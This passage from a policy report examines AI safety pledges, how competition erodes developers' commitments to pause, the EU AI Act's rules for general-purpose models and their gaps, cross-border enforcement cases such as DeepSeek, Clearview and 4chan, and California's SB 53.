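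Research on the American chemical industry suggests that a voluntary programme can attract the heavier polluters. In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared companies inside and outside Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, which at the time had no explicit sanctions. They found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes and concluded that sanctions, such as expelling members that fall short, help to keep heavier polluters from joining.

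Signatories of AI pledges don't seem to be worse than outsiders in this way, but there are signs of selection. Among the White House signatories, Wang and colleagues gave the six highest scores to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share information about threats. All six had signed in the first round, perhaps because they already did much of what the text asked.

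The Accord gives stronger evidence. Its signatories had higher safety scores than the other companies, but the Accord can't have caused the difference, because the scores rest on evidence from almost four months before they signed.

The Seoul commitments look more like the toothless pledge in the table. Seven of the nine companies in the index signed them, including two of the three with failing grades, Mistral and xAI. The institute still found no published safety framework at Mistral or Zhipu in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

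### How outsiders weaken the promises of signatories

Developers outside a pledge can also affect what the signatories are willing to promise. Some companies' safety policies used to commit them to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds, whatever their competitors did. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such commitments by mid-2026. Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's policy allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

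The arithmetic of the strict pledge helps explain these changes. The company with a g of 5 signs because its expected cost is only 4, less than the 10 it gains from signing. But if keeping the promise while a rival ignores it cost the company another 10 in lost business, its expected cost would rise to 12 and it would stay out too. It could safely sign a pledge that applied only when its rivals were also bound, but that pledge would require nothing of the company while even one serious rival stayed outside.

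Companies have a reasonable case for making their restraint depend on what their competitors do. If the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. The reviewers object that when every company sets this condition, none has to go first and standards fall together. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says in the summary published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

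How soon a paused leader would lose its position depends partly on how far behind its rivals are. If Anthropic had stopped on 3 December and Moonshot had kept up its earlier pace, Moonshot would have needed roughly three months to catch up, on Raschka's measure. It might take longer if Chinese developers depend on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, because a pause by the leader would then slow them down too. Tom's Hardware reports that many people believe these developers owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of them deny it. It also reports an estimate that tighter controls on distillation could widen the lag to nine months, which would give a careful leader more time.

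In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said that a slowdown or pause should remain an option, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also backed a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, the companies would pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None of the three companies has committed to move first, and their proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

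Non-signatories are only part of the reason for this caution. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are one another's closest competitors, and each signed all the pledges. A signatory that breaks its pledge puts the same pressure on its rivals as a company that never signed.

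## The EU AI Act and companies that did not sign its code of practice

A company that does not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must still meet all its duties under the AI Act, but it gives up a convenient way of proving that it does. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026 and used it within the month.

### Who the Act covers

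The duties fall on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops it (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under their own name. Providers can be companies, people or public authorities based anywhere in the world, whether or not they charge for the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list ways of placing a model on the market, including selling access over the internet, uploading the model to a public repository for download in the EU, and building it into a chatbot or phone app offered there. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

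As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of computing work) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes roughly that much computing. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess falls outside the definition, no matter how much computing its training took.

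The strictest duties apply to systemic-risk models, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The provider can seek an exemption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by citing good safeguards. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

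Article 53 of the Act sets out the basic duties, and Article 55 adds more for systemic-risk models. The table shows which duties apply to whom.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
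| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft | No | No | Yes |

The Act deals with companies that have no office in Europe mainly through a representative. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint one in writing before it places a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the technical documentation for ten years, and answers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

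A provider that ignores the Act should therefore soon lose its representative, which would also put it in breach of Article 54. That article gives the Commission a contact in Europe and a set of documents, but it does not make the representative pay the provider's fines. The contact and documents are useful against a disorganised or reluctant company, but much less so against one that never appoints a representative.

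### The code and the companies outside it

Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for those with systemic-risk models. The Commission's list of signatories, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, includes 21 companies that signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs.

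xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show some other way that it complies on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list. Neither is any major Chinese developer, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Kroet reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said this over-reach would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe and stunt the European companies that want to build on them.

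In guidelines it published the same day, the Commission said that a company may refuse to sign the code but must still show that it complies with the Act. In principle this answers Meta's objection, because if the code does demand more than the Act, Meta can comply with the Act without meeting the code's extra demands.

In practice, Meta would have to persuade the Commission that it had correctly judged what the Act requires. The guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the code, so the Commission may still judge a company against the code even if the company considers it too demanding.

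Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but signing creates no legal presumption that they comply. Only European technical standards can create that presumption. Signatories may also withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission.

### What a non-signatory has to do

For a company outside the code, compliance involves these steps:

1. It works out which of its models the Act covers and notifies the Commission of any with systemic risk. Signatories have to do this too.
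2. It finds another adequate way to meet each duty and demonstrates this to the Commission, as Article 53 requires.
3. It reports its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* direct non-signatories to send these reports through a secure EU platform.
4. It explains why the measures are good enough. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which goes through the measures in the code and shows what the company does in place of each.
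5. It prepares for more requests for information, and more requests for access to its models, than a signatory would get. The Commission's reasoning is that it knows less about how such a company complies.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the Commission gives no legal basis for expecting information from non-signatories before requesting it. Article 53 does say that non-signatories "shall demonstrate" adequate means of compliance, but it sets no deadline or format. The gap analysis is only an example in a non-binding document. A company could probably send nothing until it received a formal request, but it would then have to produce everything by the Commission's deadline.

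The advantages of signing are mostly procedural. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, and it promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith. It must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

Information about non-signatories can also come from other companies. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets a business that has built an AI system on someone else's model report the model's provider for breaking the Act, even if the provider has not signed the code.

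### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, a few weeks after security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

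Sources disagree on the date of the AI Office's first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date can't be right, because Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August. Mätzler is also well placed to know, as a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office. Mondaq's date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, which was published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

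The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions and that a separate group received the safety questions. But on 1 September the Commission put the total across both subjects at more than 30, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Virkkunen's later breakdown fits that total. She said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about 10 companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety and about 20 companies about copyright. The total is probably a little over 30, but it could count requests rather than companies, since nobody has said whether any company was in both groups.

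Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests even though they had signed the whole code. The Commission has not published a full list, and Meta did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether it had received a request.

### Whether a company may ignore a "simple" request

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, used the same phrase when he declined to name the recipients, TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports. The word "simple" matters because elsewhere in the Act a company may lawfully leave a simple request unanswered. Mondaq explains that this applies to certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75. A company that does answer can be fined if its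 reply is false or misleading.

The rules for general-purpose models have no such option. Under Article 91, the provider or its representative "shall supply" what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. A company that received one of the August letters therefore had to answer it, regardless of the letter's title.

The title might still help a company that didn't reply, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches and the company could argue that it reasonably took "simple" to mean voluntary. Euractiv describes a more forgiving procedure, in which the Commission sends a second request before it considers a fine for not replying. The company's argument would be hard to believe after that second request.

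### What has happened since August

Many of the companies replied. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies. By then the Commission had announced no findings of wrongdoing and no penalties.

If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself under Article 92. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows evaluators to ask for access to the source code, the model's weights and the servers that run it, up to the full access that the provider's own employees have. Evaluators may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what they are testing.

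Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can order a model kept off the market as an interim measure before completing a full investigation, if there is a risk of serious damage and, on first examination, a breach of the Act.

Commission spokesman Regnier publicly raised the possibility of a model recall on 11 September, after questions about OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned this power in connection with specific incidents. But Regnier's statement was a warning, and he said such measures were for extreme cases.

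### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion | 3% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed limit applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined more than its entire annual turnover, but the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

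How much a fine deters depends on how likely it is. If full compliance cost the larger company €60 million a year, a 2% yearly chance of the maximum fine would be enough to make compliance the cheaper choice. For the smaller company, with compliance costs of €3 million a year, the chance would have to reach 20%. Actual fines would probably be well below the maximum, so both percentages would need to be higher.

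A fine would also take time. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose the fine. Each formal request or other investigative step restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time spent in court.

The likelihood of a fine also depends on politics. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes a letter from researchers and campaigners urging the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. But when the Commission fined Google, an American company like Meta and xAI, €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American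 companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

### Models used only inside a company

The Act is mainly a law about products, so it is less likely to apply to a model used only inside the company that developed it. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A laboratory in Singapore that trained a very capable model, used it only to speed up its own research and never offered it in Europe would probably have no duties under Article 53 or 55.

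Internal use can count as placing a model on the market. The guidelines give the example of a model that is essential to a service the company sells to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. If the Singapore firm used its private model to decide which German customers to insure, it could not avoid the Act by arguing that it had never released the model.

The position of systemic-risk models is less clear. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act's preamble exempts purely internal uses unless the model poses a systemic risk. It seems a stretch to read this as covering every systemic-risk model, even one that never leaves the laboratory. The exception belongs to a rule about models that a provider builds into its own systems and then makes available or puts into service, and a preamble can't by itself extend a law to a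 model with no connection to the EU.

Developers that intend to sell in Europe come under the Act before they release a model. The Commission expects providers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, which it counts from the start of the main training run. A company that finished training a model in January, used it internally for six months and released it in Europe in July would have to notify the Commission long before July. However, Orrick found that the guidelines do not really explain how the other duties apply before release.

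### Developers that exclude the EU

A developer can also try to avoid the Act by keeping its model out of Europe. Suppose the Singapore firm supplies its model to a software company in Brazil, which puts it into an accounting program and sells the program in Spain. Under the guidelines, the Singapore firm is the model's provider even though it never dealt with a European customer. If its contract with the Brazilian company clearly and unequivocally rules out distribution and use in the EU, the Brazilian company becomes the provider instead.

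The exclusion moves the duties to the Brazilian company. It would then have to publish a summary of training data that it had probably never seen, and it might be unable to test or document the model properly. Most likely, either the program stays out of Spain or the Singapore firm agrees to help.

Relying on a licence clause that forbids European use of an open-weight model is riskier. The guidelines do not settle whether such a clause is enough if Europeans can still download the files. The clause might also disqualify the developer from the open-source exemption, because a free and open-source licence has to let anyone obtain and use the model. If the Commission then decided that the exclusion was not clear enough, the developer would have to meet all the duties that apply to a closed model.

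Even if the EU succeeds in keeping a model off its market, this only stops the model from being offered there, and someone outside the EU could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon.

### Open-source models below the systemic-risk level

Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level don't need to prepare technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The EU reasons that openness already provides much of the transparency the other duties are meant to ensure.

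To qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model without paying. A model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires large users to buy a separate licence. The licence may include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

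The bigger weakness is how the Commission counts computing power. A developer that trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) has to count the computing used to produce any outputs that aren't publicly accessible, but not the computing used to train the stronger model. For example, a developer might spend 10^24 FLOP generating answers from a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 3 × 10^24 FLOP training its own model on them. Its total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the systemic-risk threshold, even if the new model is nearly as capable as the stronger one. The Commission could still designate the new model, but it would first have to notice the model and show that it qualifies.

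People who modify an open-weight model usually take on no duties. The Commission generally regards them as providers of a new model only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less. The one-third threshold is only indicative, and the Commission could argue that removing safeguards significantly increased the systemic risk, but it expects few modifiers to qualify as providers.

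### Models released before August 2025

Providers that placed models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply with the Act. They do not have to retrain a model if that is impossible, or if tracing its training data would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify what is missing.

A provider may be able to keep updating a model that was on sale in 2025 without losing the exemption's extra time, because the Commission considers it the same model when its own developer trains it further. But a model that starts from a new large training run gets no extension. Developers have released several generations of models since August 2025, and the exemption has only eight months left, so these updates are a smaller problem than distillation or internal use.

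### What the Act means for the four test developers

The Act applies most fully to the laboratory outside Paris. If it offers a general-purpose model in the EU, it has the same duties as Mistral, which signed the code, and can expect more questions. It needs no representative because it is based in the EU, and its bank accounts, staff and data centre are there too. But if it used its models only for research, it would benefit from the same gap as a foreign laboratory.

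The Singapore firm comes under the Act as soon as it offers its model to the insurer in Munich, and it has to appoint a representative before then. If it appoints nobody and ignores the Commission's letters, it can be fined up to €15 million, or more if its turnover is above €500 million, although the fine may be hard to collect in Singapore. An order to withdraw the model from the EU market would threaten the sale to the insurer. The insurer could also file a complaint if it had built its own claims system on the model.

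The Seoul institute's duties depend largely on the size of its model. If the model is below 10^25 FLOP, the institute must provide a copyright policy and a training summary but doesn't need a representative in Europe. It might argue that it has no duties at all, because the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". Offering the model for free doesn't settle whether the activity is commercial, and the Commission counts an upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market. But the Commission also said that models made purely for research by non-commercial groups were not representative of what the Act should cover. If the model is above the threshold and the activity is commercial, the institute has the full set of duties, including appointing a representative, though a recall order could stop only new downloads.

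The Act does not cover the military laboratory. A public authority can be a provider, but the laboratory places nothing on the EU market, and the Act also exempts military AI. The Commission therefore has no legal basis for sending it even a simple request.

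## Enforcing national rules against companies abroad

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are too new to show what happens when a foreign company refuses to cooperate. Privacy and online safety regulators have more experience with companies that have no local office and say the law doesn't apply to them. Courts in the regulators' own countries have mostly found that it does. The regulators have collected very little money from these companies, but many of the companies have changed what they do or left the market.

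### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek how its chatbot used personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to. It said it had removed its app from Italian app stores and that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, did not apply to it.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, confirmed in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) that DeepSeek's app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but found that the website still worked and registered users could still log in. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and the Garante had no doubt that DeepSeek was doing so. It found several breaches, including the failure to appoint an EU representative, and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately.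 The order carried no fine, but ignoring it could lead to fines and criminal penalties.

The order covers only the service that DeepSeek runs. Anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run them without sending the company any data. TRT World's *As Italy and US Navy ban DeepSeek* reports that India planned to do much the same on a larger scale by hosting the models on local servers to address privacy concerns.

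DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which objected that the chatbot did not properly warn Italian users about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). In December 2025 the authority closed its case in return for binding commitments, which Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out, including adding a permanent warning in Italian below the box where users type. Less than a year earlier, the company had said it was not in the Italian market. Still, the warning is a small concession, and the deal did not lift the privacy order, which came from a different authority.

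### Clearview AI in Europe

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the public internet and lets police forces search them. It has said its database holds more than 30 billion images. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was complying, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million, and none of the four authorities appears to have collected its fines.

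In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. Clearview appealed, and a tribunal overturned both decisions in October 2023, ruling that the company's work fell outside the scope of the law because it served only foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025.

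The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's further appeal in October 2026. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* sets out the main dispute. UK law can apply to a foreign company whose data processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. Clearview argues that any monitoring is done by its customers. The ICO replies that collecting and organising the photographs is already monitoring. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the campaign group Privacy International also argues that serving foreign police does not exempt a company.

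If the ICO is right, a company can come under British data protection law without an office, assets or even a customer in Britain. A Canadian court went nearly as far in February 2026, when it held that British Columbia's privacy law applied to Clearview. BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026) notes that the law can apply even after a company stops doing business in the province. But a ruling on jurisdiction doesn't give a regulator access to a company's money in the United States.

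### Ofcom and 4chan

Britain's Online Safety Act requires websites with users in the UK to assess the risk of illegal content and keep children away from pornography, wherever the company is based. In August 2025 Ofcom, the regulator, said it intended to fine the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its requests for information. 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington later that month. In October Ofcom imposed the fine, its first under the Act.

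In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000. According to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*, £450,000 of this was for having no age checks, and 4chan faced further penalties for each day it failed to comply. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, responded with an AI-generated cartoon of a giant hamster. He also said that 4chan operated only in the United States, where the First Amendment protected its conduct, City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’* reports.

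An American court dismissed 4chan's lawsuit against Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom had sovereign immunity, which generally protects foreign states and their agencies from being sued (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator* quotes the judge as saying that 4chan was trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". If Ofcom ever tried to collect a fine in the United States, 4chan could raise its objections then.

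The judge also suggested that those objections might succeed. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes him as saying that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and don't necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties at all. These remarks were not part of the ruling, so they aren't binding, but they give Ofcom little reason to seek enforcement in American courts.

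Ofcom has had similar trouble collecting from other companies. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, reports that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount imposed.

Many more of the companies changed their conduct than paid their fines. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October that only three of the 11 services were still available in the UK without having dealt with the risks, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*. Four had "geo-blocked" the UK, meaning they turned away visitors who appeared to be there. In LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines*, she puts the number that had complied or left at nine, rather than eight.

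These figures don't show that the fines caused the changes, and the companies that remain are the most defiant. A company's withdrawal from a country is also a better result for Ofcom than it would be for an AI regulator. A pornography site that blocks British visitors no longer shows pornography to most British children, but an AI model can still do harm in a country where nobody sells it.

Large companies behave differently because they have more to lose locally. Meta, X and TikTok also objected to Ofcom's demands for information, but they took their case to the British courts. They lost on 30 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026).

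### Why foreign courts rarely collect fines

To recover an unpaid fine, Ofcom asks a British court for a judgment that the company owes the money as a debt. Bailiffs can then seize any assets the company has in Britain. If it has none, Ofcom has to find assets abroad and persuade a court there to recognise the British judgment. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* says that some companies deliberately incorporate in places where they have to disclose little about themselves.

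Turning a fine into a debt may not help a government collect it in the United States, because an American court can look at what the debt is for, and the rule against enforcing foreign penalties may still apply. Without such a rule, courts would have to collect penalties for every government in the world or decide which governments' policies deserve their help.

A treaty can allow one country to enforce another's fines, and EU countries collect some of each other's. But the main global treaty on recognising court judgments, the 2019 Hague Convention, covers civil and commercial matters. The law firm Katten points out that it excludes administrative matters, which makes it a doubtful basis for enforcing a regulator's fine.

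In the United States, free speech can be a second obstacle. In 1995, a court in Washington refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment. An AI company fined for failing to report a serious incident might find a free speech argument harder to make, but it could still rely on the rule against enforcing foreign penalties.

### Putting pressure on a company without collecting a fine

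Regulators have other tools, most of which act through people or businesses in their own territory. Nearly all work better against a hosted service, which the developer runs on its own or rented computers, than against a model that people have downloaded.

| Tool | Hosted service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking by internet providers | Stops most casual users | Can stop some new downloads, but not use of existing copies |
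| Removal from app stores | Stops new installations, but not use of the website | Almost no effect |
| Pressure on payment and hosting firms | Strong if the service needs local revenue or a host with local assets | A host can delete its own copy, but a free model has no payments to stop |
| Liability for business customers | Strong against sales to companies | Works against companies that use the model openly |
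| Action against executives who travel | Can work if they visit | Can deter future releases, but recalls nothing |

Ofcom needs a court order to make internet providers block a site, and it can seek one only while the site is breaking its safety duties. If a company geo-blocks the UK and leaves its fine unpaid, Ofcom can't have its site blocked for the debt alone. Griffiths suggests changing this, and clarifying that an order can extend to mirror sites (copies of a blocked site at other addresses) without a new hearing. The second change would matter for open-weight models, because anyone can upload them again elsewhere.

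Users can get round a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location. Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement* cites Ofcom data showing that British VPN use has almost doubled since the Act took effect. Byrne says that 4chan has already accounted for a British block. A block would probably do more damage to a company that sells AI to businesses, because a customer such as an insurer is unlikely to rely on a VPN to process its claims.

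When only some companies obey a rule, users can also move to those that don't. Pornhub's owner says the site's British traffic has fallen by 77%, and that sites ignoring the rules made up seven of the top ten search results for "free porn" in June 2026. The company has an interest in saying so, but people who dislike the restrictions on a compliant chatbot could similarly switch to one that ignores the rules.

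Apple and Google have offices and assets in Europe, so they have good reason to obey a European order to remove an app from their app stores. DeepSeek removed its own app in Italy, but its website remained open. People usually get model weights elsewhere, so removing an app does little to stop the weights from spreading.

**Payment and hosting firms.** A British court can order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a site that keeps breaking the Online Safety Act. A regulator can also pressure a hosting firm that has something to lose in the regulator's country. Many of these firms are American, and in August 2025 the head of the FTC warned more than a dozen technology companies, including Amazon and Cloudflare, about obeying foreign demands. *4chan refuses to pay UK Online Safety Act fines* quotes the warning that "censoring Americans to comply with a foreign power's laws" may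 itself be illegal. A firm that cuts off only British users takes less risk than one that deletes a model for everyone.

Regulators can enforce national rules against a foreign company's local business customers. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview's software, so it didn't need to collect anything from Clearview. The fine also gave other Swedish agencies a reason not to use the software. The same method works when a local company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, because the company must obey local law no matter who trained the model. It does little against criminals who run a model in secret.

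**Executives who travel.** The Online Safety Act makes some failures to cooperate a crime, and Katten warns that individuals could face arrest if they visit Britain. France arrested Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, near Paris in August 2024 over crimes committed on the messaging service. The following month, Telegram said it would give the authorities more information about suspected criminals. Arrest is a drastic measure that requires a criminal offence and an identifiable suspect. Breaking the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would not be grounds for arrest, because the penalties are fines, not prison.

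### The objection from sovereignty and free speech

In *The Law of the Webserver is the Law of the Website* (2025), Byrne argues that a website should be governed by the law of the country where its servers are. On this view, Britain may block 4chan at home but should not give orders to Americans whose speech is lawful in their own country. If every country could fine any site its residents can open, a small publisher would have to follow the laws of nearly two hundred countries, including those that punish dissent.

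Some American politicians want to retaliate against foreign regulators. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes Byrne on two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act. Either would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom in September and let Americans sue foreign regulators in US courts over their orders. If one became law, the risk of being sued might make regulators more cautious about fining American companies, even if they never lost a case.

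Ofcom replies that a company serving people in the UK must obey UK law, just as a foreign toymaker may not sell unsafe toys to British children. It adds that the Act does not require sites to restrict what people in other countries can see. A company that dislikes the rules can leave the UK market fairly easily by geo-blocking UK users.

The comparison with toys is convincing for a company that signs contracts and takes payments in the country. It is weaker for a free website that does nothing to attract British visitors, although 4chan could turn them away and has chosen not to. It doesn't fit Clearview, because the company has no British market to leave. The case for regulating Clearview has to rest on what it does to the people in its photographs. This is a version of the effects principle, which American courts helped to establish.

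AI safety rules also raise a problem that geo-blocking can't solve. If Europe required a developer to secure its model's weights against theft, the developer could hardly do this for European users only. Such a duty governs how the company operates at home, so the sovereignty objection is stronger than it is for age checks. But European governments also have a better reason to insist, because a stolen model could cause harm in Europe.

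### The foreign seller and the open-weight publisher

The Singapore firm has less to fear from an AI Act fine than from losing the insurer in Munich, which has German assets and its own regulator to worry about. If the firm behaved like most of the companies Ofcom fined, it would comply or leave the European market, and might never pay the fine. But the threat is only as large as the firm's European business, so a firm with one small customer there might leave without much regret.

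The institute in Seoul has no customers or payments that a European regulator could cut off. The regulator could approach the hosting site, and it could act against a Portuguese company that built a product on the model. If the institute's researchers refused to help, the regulator would have little else to threaten them with.

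## United States law on developers that have signed nothing

Foreign regulators struggle to collect fines from American companies. American authorities can sue those companies at home, but they have mostly lacked a law to enforce. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, so the legal duties of a developer that refuses every pledge come mainly from state law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law came first, and a company's duties under it are the same whether or not it has signed a pledge.

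### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a broad, general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun a training run meant to exceed that. The threshold is ten times the EU's for systemic-risk models. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. The table is based on the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

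| Under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model on release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
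| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

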